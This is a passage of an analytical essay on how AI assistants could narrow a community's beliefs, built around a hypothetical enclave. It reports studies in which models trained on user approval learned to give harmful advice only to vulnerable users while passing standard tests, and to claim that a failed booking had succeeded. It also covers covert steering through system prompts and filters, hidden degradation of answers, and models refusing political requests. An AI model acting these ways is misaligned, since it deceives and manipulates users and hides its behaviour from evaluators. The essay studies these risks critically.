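For example, suppose that 20 out of 1,000 users are easily led. (The numbers are invented.) They ask whether to start drinking again, and 90% of them approve if the model encourages them, but only 30% if it advises against it. Among the other 980, 20% approve of encouragement and 80% of honest advice. The expected number of thumbs-up is:

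- honest advice for everyone: 980 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.3 = 790
- encouragement for everyone: 980 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.9 = 214
- encouragement only for the 20: 980 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.9 = 802

The last approach beats the others by only 12 thumbs-up in a thousand, but training can produce it even if no one intends it, much as the recommender in the earlier example learned to make people angrier.

Williams and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model, using other language models to simulate the users. When every user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft within a few rounds of training. When only 2% did, it still learned to give harmful answers to those users and appropriate ones to nearly all the others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language detected no change in that model.

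The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the tests. In another set of conversations, the model had to book a ticket with a faulty tool, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying but began to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If Ruth's assistant warned her about snow on the road to her sister's, it might have learned to do so in the same way, without any instruction from the council.

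The main weakness of these experiments is that they used simulated users. Real people may be harder to read, and may rate bad advice poorly once it has harmed them. But Williams and colleagues point out that the problem can arise even if only a small minority of users reward harmful answers. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

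A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had released the update despite concerns from its expert testers.

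This confirms that training on users' approval can make a widely used model more sycophantic. It doesn't confirm the targeting, because OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour. Flattery that reached only the 2% of users most open to it would have been harder to catch, because the other 98% would have had no reason to complain.

### Delusions

News reports and lawsuits have described people who developed delusions, harmed themselves or died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Cheng and colleagues note that some of these cases involved sycophantic AI. The chatbot's agreement plausibly contributes. If someone says the neighbours are sending coded messages, a friend will probably object, but a sycophantic chatbot may ask what the messages say. The person then has a reason to tell it more, and each reply can build on the last.

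Such cases can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused it. More than a billion people now use AI tools of this kind, according to Hedrih. In a group that large, many people would develop delusions every month even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have been talking to one. Someone who is becoming ill may also spend more time with a chatbot because other people have started to disagree with them or keep their distance. The chatbot could then worsen a delusion it didn't start.

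The trials described here can't settle the matter either, because they are too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a month of daily conversations caused delusions in one person in 10,000. About 6,200 people in the French trial were assigned to talk to an AI, so there would be a better than even chance of seeing no cases. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean 100,000 cases. A better test would compare medical records from similar groups of people who used more and less sycophantic versions of a model. It would cover a much longer period than the three days before OpenAI began withdrawing its update.

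### Side effects and deliberate control

An operator who wanted to direct a community's feelings would have to do more than any of these systems did. They would need to choose an emotion and its object, such as unease about the city, produce it in most of the members and sustain it for years. Facebook tried to change people's moods, but it barely changed the words they used. The companion apps' farewells prolonged conversations by about a minute. Kirk and colleagues made people more attached to an AI, which is very different from making them afraid of a place.

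Some evidence suggests that it would be difficult to control feelings deliberately. People got used to the friendly models, and the most effusive one put them off. Feelings also depend on events that an assistant doesn't control. If the valley's only shop runs out of flour in February, a cheerful bulletin may make people angrier.

But the operator of an enclave would have advantages that these researchers lacked. It would know who was lonely, because people tell chatbots a great deal. In Kirk's trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average. The operator could also reach everyone at once. The experiments treated scattered individuals, whose friends and families felt much as before and may have influenced them to return to their earlier feelings. In the valley, Ruth's neighbours would share her unease about the city.

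To measure this, researchers would have to randomly assign whole towns to either an assistant that promoted a particular feeling or an ordinary assistant, and keep the residents from finding out. An ethics board would be very unlikely to approve that.

The council might not need deliberate control. It would like Ruth to stay away from her sister, and an assistant whose makers trained it only to please her could keep her away by agreeing with her about the quarrel every night.

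## Dependence on one source and the narrowing of beliefs

Ruth has never measured the distance to the nearest city or tested the vaccines her son was given. Like everyone else, she learned most of what she knows from other people. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that relying on others in this way can be rational. If Ruth has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, she has good reason to hold it too, and working things out for herself would sometimes be less rational.

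Suppose a user's assistant answers 90% of questions correctly and she would get 60% right alone. If she always follows it, she is right 90% of the time. If she overrules it on one question in five, picked at random, she is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of the time. Overruling it helps only if she can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

To do that she needs either another source or enough skill of her own, and skill can fade. Shaw and Nave, two Wharton researchers, cite work by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on how repeatedly deferring to AI during endoscopies can make doctors worse at diagnosing without it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes two who got stuck while using AI and responded by using it more. One could not work out alone what had gone wrong and solved the problem only when a newer model explained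 it, but Ruth has no newer model to ask.

Trust in an assistant can also grow faster than its accuracy justifies. If the assistant is right about the weather every morning, Ruth may come to trust what it tells her about the city as well.

### When people accept wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a pair of boots and a tin of polish cost $110 together, and the boots cost $100 more than the polish, most people first think the polish costs $10, but it costs $5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could ask a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

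People with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% exaggerates its influence, because the chatbot was making a mistake that many people would have made anyway. Accuracy is a better measure:

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
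| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

These figures also support Hardwig's point. If people kept using the chatbot in the same way, and it was right on a share x of the puzzles, they would solve 71.0x + 31.5(1 − x) per cent of them. That is higher than 45.8% whenever x is above about 0.36, so on puzzles this hard, even a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could help people solve more of them.

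But people couldn't tell how good it was. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without, and their confidence did not fall detectably when they had received more wrong answers. In a later experiment, the researchers paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about twice as many as those who got neither. In the valley, the assistant would often supply the feedback too, as when it marks Ruth's son's history essay after teaching him the history.

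Having an AI to ask also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer any of them. In one of the five experiments, people without the AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

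Money helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and saw a reminder before every question, those with the AI declined to answer 8% of questions instead of 2%. People without it declined 41% under the same terms. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as Ruth's morning news does.

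Film trivia is a harsh test because participants had probably used other AI systems that were usually right, and they had no warning that this one would be different. Their trust may have been a sensible habit that the researchers designed the test to make fail. An operator could exploit the same habit by keeping an assistant accurate about nearly everything and misleading people on a few subjects that matter to the operator.

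One possible defence is to let an AI help with the work without showing its answer, though this can also make its help much less useful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared this approach with showing people a model's two most likely answers. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the model had got right, with no significant gain on those it had got wrong. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They showed less sign of relying too much on the model, but they were 25 points less accurate than the first group on questions it had got right.

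### Signs of dependence in real conversations

The researchers planted the errors in these experiments, so the results can't show how often dependence does harm in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They had AI models rate each conversation for three risks: that it could distort the user's picture of reality, that the user was handing over moral judgements, and that the user was handing over personal decisions.

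Sharma and colleagues care about whether people end up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. They do not count deference as harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and someone with satellite navigation loses little by forgetting how to steer by the stars.

A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. If each of the valley's four thousand residents had one conversation a day about their relationships, about 320 of those conversations would carry a moderate or severe risk at that rate.

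The chatbot rarely invented facts in these conversations. More often it agreed with what the user already suspected, or sounded certain about something nobody could know. The most common subject was what another person was thinking. Ruth's assistant did something similar when it told her that her sister had seemed unhappy for a long time.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018%, users regretted something they had done, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some of them wrote, "It wasn't me." Both figures are probably too low, since most people who regret taking advice don't tell the chatbot. Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to the average one. They rated conversations lower when they regretted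 something, but not when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

Among conversations that users had rated, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. People may have begun to confide more, or different people may have been giving ratings.

The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who marked every mild case as "none" would pass it. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't detect someone's beliefs narrowing over a year. The people in these conversations had all chosen Claude and could consult other sources, so they are a poor guide to how dependent the valley's residents would become.

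### One mistake shared by everyone

A source can make each person better informed and still make a community worse at catching errors. Suppose 101 residents have to answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

sum over k from 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 98%

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If people are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, a large enough majority is almost always right.

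If all 101 residents instead copy an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person is right more often than the 60% they managed independently. But the majority is now wrong one time in ten instead of one time in fifty, and when it is wrong, all 101 people are wrong together, so nobody is left to notice the mistake. When a majority of independent residents is wrong, usually at least forty or so people still disagree, and somebody may listen to them.

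The community could keep some people who work things out for themselves. If 41 of the 101 did so, the majority among them would be right about 90% of the time, making it as reliable as the AI. About 25 of them would disagree with the AI when it was wrong, compared with about 16 when it was right. With only 11 independent people, their majority would be right about 75% of the time. But each of these people would have to accept being wrong more often than the neighbours who copy, and most of the benefit would go to everyone else.

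Residents of an ordinary town share schools, newspapers and prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent and the 98% figure is too high. When each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem also implies that a majority is even less likely to be right than one person. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. If everyone who failed gave the same tempting wrong answer, a majority of 101 people would be right only about one time in five. On questions like that, a community would be right much more often if it copied the AI.

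A second AI system would be easier to arrange as a check than forty-one independent residents, but it would be useful only if it didn't make all the same mistakes as the first. If two systems were each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18% of questions and both be wrong on only 1%.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, both when one model answers repeatedly and when different models answer. In its best-known example, models' metaphors about time fell into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and did not find the two groups. The earlier study had also compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have less in common.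 Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, but they could reduce it by changing the prompt, and they leave open whether the problem is real. Even when two models choose the same metaphor, they don't necessarily share any false beliefs.

### A loop between people and models

Language models learn from people's writing and ratings, so they can repeat a community's own beliefs back to it with the authority of an AI. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback loop could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can't change, a state they call lock-in.

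To illustrate the mathematical model, suppose the valley's residents want to know what percentage of people who moved to the city are happy there.

1. Each day, every resident gets a little new evidence, such as a letter from a cousin. It is sometimes misleading but right on average.
2. Each resident gives the assistant an estimate and a degree of confidence in it.
3. The assistant combines the estimates. It multiplies each resident's stated confidence by λ₁, which measures how much it trusts them.
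4. The assistant announces the result. Each resident combines it with their own evidence, after multiplying the assistant's stated confidence by λ₂, which measures how much they trust it.

In the last step, residents mistakenly treat the announcement as new evidence, although it already includes what they told the assistant the day before. They become too confident because they count their own letters twice, and the assistant then collects and announces their overconfident views.

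Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much confidence comes back after one trip round the loop. If N counts the assistant and all the residents, there are N − 1 residents. One unit of the assistant's confidence adds λ₂ units to each resident's, and each of them passes λ₁ times that amount back. The assistant receives

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is greater than 1, the echo grows exponentially with each trip. Evidence from letters grows only by a steady amount each day, so new letters eventually hardly count. The residents become extremely confident in a figure that depends heavily on the earliest letters and is almost certainly wrong. If the product is 1 or less, the evidence eventually leads everybody to the truth. In simulations with a product of 0.9, the estimates approached the true value, while with 1.1 every run settled on a false one.

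The threshold is low if trust in each person doesn't fall as the group grows. With 100 residents, the product exceeds 1 if λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1. With 4,000, both need only be above about 0.016. But people probably trust each member of a large group less, as Qiu and colleagues point out. If the assistant gave each of the 4,000 residents a weight of 1/4,000, in effect averaging their confidence, the condition would become λ₂ > 1. This is a much stronger requirement, because residents would have to trust the assistant more than its own stated confidence justified, though some might.

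Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a language model. A small OpenAI model played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and also played an authority that summarised the group's opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up clustered near one extreme. However, they were all copies of one model, had been told how much to trust the authority, and received no new evidence during the debate. Real people might lose interest or ask the authority where it got its information.

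### What the chat logs show

For evidence from real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year on a site that gave them access to ChatGPT. The researchers extracted the concepts that people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then measured how widely people's concepts were spread across the tree, focusing on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

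If the loop was narrowing people's ideas, this diversity should have fallen over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The loop should also have sped up the decline whenever a new version of a model, trained on more recent human writing, replaced an old one. On the study's main measure, the trend turned downward at all three replacements examined, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them.

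They then followed the most active 1% of users to check whether individuals had changed, rather than just the mix of people using the site. All six versions of the analysis pointed towards less diversity after updates, but the result was statistically significant in only two, and not in the main one.

This is weak support for such a large claim. A new version may answer some requests better, so people bring it different tasks and their messages change even though their beliefs don't. With only three dates, the timing could easily be a coincidence. The average user had about five conversations on the site, which is very little exposure to change anyone's morals. Diversity can also fall because people have learned something true. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest a randomised experiment in which a browser extension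 alters the chatbot's answers.

The feedback loop between an assistant and its users would be stronger in an enclave. A widely used model learns from millions of strangers, and developers also train it on problems whose answers they can check without asking anyone's opinion. If the valley's council kept adjusting its assistant using only residents' ratings, the assistant would mostly repeat the residents' own views back to them. Letters from the city would still bring in outside evidence, as long as people kept writing them.

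### The trust trap

People can also get stuck with an assistant that learns only from them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Let V stand for a person's values, M for the assistant's record of those values and E for the values that would suit the person's present circumstances. At each step, three things happen:

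- the assistant updates its record, moving M a fraction λ of the way towards V;
- the person learns from experience, which moves V a fraction w towards E;
- the assistant's advice, based on its record, pulls V a fraction α back towards M.

(The λ here is a learning speed and has nothing to do with the trust weights in the lock-in model.) If circumstances change at a constant rate, the person ends up trailing behind them by

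(α + λ) ÷ (λ × w) steps

Tomašev and colleagues mostly use λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. With these values, someone who ignores the assistant (α = 0) is 20 steps behind. The lag is 40 steps when α = 0.1 and 120 steps when α = 0.5.

In this model, people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it matches their values. The assistant trails its user by 1 ÷ λ, or 10 steps, however far behind the user is, so a person 120 steps behind sees as good a match as a person 20 steps behind. With the paper's standard settings, both people keep using the assistant more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The person and the assistant agree so closely that the person has no reason to suspect both are out of date, and a sycophantic assistant makes even the remaining mismatch hard to see.

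A sudden change does more damage. In one simulation, people with a weakly influential assistant adapted quickly after a large shock, while those with a strongly influential one stayed badly adapted and kept using it. An assistant that learns faster reduces the lag. If it updated its record completely at every step, the lag at α = 0.5 would fall from 120 steps to 30.

The model uses no human data, so its results show only what follows from its assumptions. One assumption is that people are better off keeping up with their surroundings. The valley's founders might object that the whole purpose of their settlement is to fall behind the city. The researchers acknowledge that an anchor to old values could protect people if society were moving towards something harmful, such as weaker human rights.

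Their assistant would also differ from the ones in the model because the council could give it fixed values instead of a record of Ruth's. If those values stayed at C and circumstances stayed at E, then under the same equations Ruth would settle α ÷ (α + w) of the way from E to C. With α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she would settle two-thirds of the way to what the council wants. She would still notice a mismatch with the assistant, and in an open society she might switch to another.

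### What a shared source can get right

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that relying on an AI too little can be as harmful as relying on it too much. A good shared source could correct errors that a community would otherwise keep. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) on people who believed conspiracy theories. According to Tomašev and colleagues, brief conversations with an AI reduced these beliefs by 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. A reduction of that size would lower a belief rated 80 out of 100 to 64.

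That effect lasts longer than most political persuasion by AI. This may be because people who check the corrections find them accurate, but this is a guess. In the valley, a resident who believed that the city was poisoning the river might never hear a good argument against that belief from a neighbour. A well-informed assistant could patiently supply one at any hour.

Chatbots also do fairly well when people ask them about propaganda. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, said that search engines were never perfectly neutral or useful either. An AI should be compared with the sources people would otherwise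 use, some of which are poor.

Questions about voting are harder. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that American election rules differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change with every election, so a chatbot can easily give last year's deadline or the wrong county's. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested how often this happened:

- McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.
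- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could seriously mislead voters. In two answers, the model Muse Spark gave Election Day as November 4, a day late.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a broader test by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

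The percentages differ partly because the groups asked different questions and counted different things as failures. ISD, for example, counted incomplete answers as failures in its 29% figure. Companies also objected. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

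In the test that NPR reported, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. A voter who asked two of them would therefore have a fair chance of catching a mistake. If everyone in a town used the most accurate chatbot, they would make fewer mistakes, but they would all make the same ones. Suppose that 5.9% of answers are misleading and that four thousand people each ask how to register. If their chatbots make independent mistakes, about 236 people will be misled at each election. If they all get the same answer from one system, nobody will be misled at most elections, but all four thousand will be misled at about one election in seventeen.

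If the assistant gives the wrong registration deadline, people will discover the mistake when somebody turns up at the office, finds it closed and tells the neighbours. No such event would reveal a mistake about how people in the city feel, so Ruth would have to visit her sister to find out.

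## Who decides what the AI says

If the assistant does give Ruth a false picture of the city, the slant could have entered at several points, and no single group controls them all. Suppose she asks what life there is like. The model got its general picture of cities from its training data and learned how to talk about them in post-training. The council may have instructed it, in the system prompt, to mention the crime rate. A search tool then fetches some pages about the city and not others, and a filter may block the answer before Ruth hears it.

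| Point of control | Who can change it | What an outsider can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone who publishes enough text | Very little, unless the developer releases the data |
| Post-training | The developer, or anyone who has the weights | Patterns across many answers |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the service | Odd remarks, or the model repeating its instructions |
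| Search sources | Whoever runs the service, and the sites it searches | The pages it cites, but not those it leaves out |
| Output filter | Whoever runs the service | Often an error message |

A council that rents a model over the internet can usually set most of the last three, within the company's limits. If it downloads a model, it can also do its own post-training. A council could hardly affect the data a leading company trains on, but a national government can.

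### State media in the training data

A government can fill the internet with its own text and so influence a model it has no authority over. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages of the kind developers use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the material.

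To test the effect of such text, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled articles on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The original model had called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

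A council with a language model could produce 6,400 such articles in days, while a newspaper printing one a day would need more than 17 years. But the council might not get the same result. The researchers picked a model trained on little Chinese text, so there was little other text to weaken the new articles' effect. Any model that works well in Ruth's language has been trained on an enormous amount of text about cities.

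The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human raters compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, and 75% of the time they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government. On subjects unrelated to China, they picked that answer about half the time. The team then tested models on 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within the country. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

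That pattern has other possible explanations, such as real differences of opinion between people who write in different languages, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. The models they tested were from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a member of the team, has since repeated the main tests on current models and found that the results largely hold.

The less text there is in a language, the easier it is for one group to write a large share of it. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. If the valley had its own dialect, the council could write most of the text in that dialect that any model is trained on.

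Developers can also steer a model by leaving text out of its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses one side of some debates, including the one over LGBT rights, so unfiltered data would repeat the state's view. A censor could use the same technique for the opposite purpose. But these developers published what they did and why, and anyone who objects can use a different model.

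### Chinese content rules

China directly regulates what models say. Its 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that before launching a service that could influence public opinion, companies must register it and have its security assessed. In 2024, 238 services completed the process. The state sets broad limits and audits the results, while the companies work out how to make a model comply.

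Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused less than 3% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A refusal at least suggests there is something to look up, but someone who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt that answer.

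The Chinese models also refused more often in English than the other models did, so Chinese-language training data can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, came out before the rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, though one model is only weak evidence.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what Chinese models avoid by changing only the place names in a request. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. Overall, the models refused 86% of political requests about China and 24% of the same requests about foreign countries.

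They also refused 54% of requests to help people organise in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors were similarly more concerned with stopping organising than criticism. A council could do the same by letting Ruth complain about the bus service as much as she liked, but having the assistant refuse to help her call a meeting about it.

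When Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese, the models often deflected instead of refusing, for example by referring people to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so an inspector who counted only refusals would miss them. The gap between China and other countries was also 42 points smaller in Chinese, and deflection doesn't fully explain this. The experiment shows that the models treat China differently, but it can't show whether regulation is the reason.

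American models show a milder form of the same pattern. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, nearly all of them American, for *An Export We Don't Want*. The models refused 34% of requests for material criticising the authorities in five countries that punish such criticism, and 14% of requests about five countries that don't. The requests came from Australia, where the foreign speech laws did not apply. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for political material.

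Osmonbekov points out that neither this study nor the research on state media shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. The models may instead have learned that criticising certain rulers is illegal and become cautious. An enclave's AI could acquire a restriction in the same way, without the enclave's council or anyone else choosing it.

### Filters and search results

A company can also block answers with software outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's service sometimes responded to sensitive prompts with the error message "Content Exists Risk". In a test described in *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China with a filter separate from the model's refusals.

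Filters of this kind run on the company's computers, so people who download the model don't get them, but they do get any restrictions from training, because those are in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carried over to models distilled from it, meaning models trained to imitate its answers. A council that built its assistant on one of these might never discover all the subjects the assistant avoids.

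An operator can influence answers more subtly by restricting what the assistant can search, because every answer can still be faithful to its sources. If the council allowed the assistant to search only the settlement's own bulletin, Ruth would get accurate, cited summaries of whatever the bulletin had printed. On the open web, publishers compete for the same influence. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often don't charge readers, which makes their articles easier for AI systems to collect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* adds that Russia's English-language state media covers international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's mostly covers Ukraine. An assistant looking for free English articles about a third country might therefore find more from Russia.

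### Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa whatever they had asked, including in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, according to Velez and colleagues. SpaceDaily reports that when one person asked Grok why it was so interested in the subject, it answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to bring the subject up.

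xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt in the early hours of May 14. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reports. The company said that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and public system prompts, but, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes, it did not reveal what happened to the staff involved.

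If xAI's account is right, a very small number of people changed, without their employer's approval, what Grok told the public. Users noticed because the result was absurd. A prompt that made Grok mention South Africa only when someone asked about farming or emigration might have lasted much longer. Seven months after the incident, xAI announced the agreement to put Grok into El Salvador's schools.

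An operator can also use a second model to make covert remarks harder to notice. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues had another AI check whether each covert remark fitted the conversation. If a remark in the closing paragraph of a reply seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it. They did this to keep the assistant subtle, and a council could do it for the same reason.

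### A hidden safeguard at Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5. When users asked for help building a leading language model, a hidden safeguard made Claude less effective. Social media users soon accused the company of secretly sabotaging researchers.

Anthropic's document supports part of this accusation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, which lists three methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and lightly retraining it. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. On June 11 the company replaced the safeguard with a visible one that passes such requests to an older model, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

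The safeguard weakened technical help, and nothing in the document suggests that Anthropic used it to influence anyone's opinions. But the same three methods could be used to steer opinions. If four thousand residents each asked ten questions a day, altering 0.03% of the answers would mean altering 12 a day, and a council could choose which ones.

A reasonable argument for secrecy is that people trying to get around a visible block can see when they have succeeded. But when the block is hidden, users can't report its mistakes. A safety researcher whose request the system misclassified would get poor help and might blame the model or themselves. The critics learned about the safeguard by reading Anthropic's document, so the episode doesn't show that outsiders would have detected it by testing the model.

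### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that uses the government's buying power to influence models. Federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order covers only federal purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate private ones.

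*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), turned this into terms for new contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) has issued a letter on applying them. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo does not ban any particular model and mainly requires sellers to provide information. Lawfare criticises the memo for letting companies assess themselves and for leaving existing contracts largely unchanged.

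This is far weaker than the Chinese system, in which a company can't launch a service without the state's approval. However, the order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as the most worrying ideology, and gives examples of bias in only one political direction. A company that wanted federal contracts might decide that the safest way to be neutral was to have its model give answers the administration would like. Since most companies sell similar models to everyone, other customers could then get the same answers. It is unclear whether this has happened, but comparing models from before and after the order would help to find out.

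Under the disclosure rule, the valley's council would have to publish its system prompt, so Ruth could read the instruction about favouring good news. She still couldn't see what the model had learned in training.

### How firmly a model holds a line

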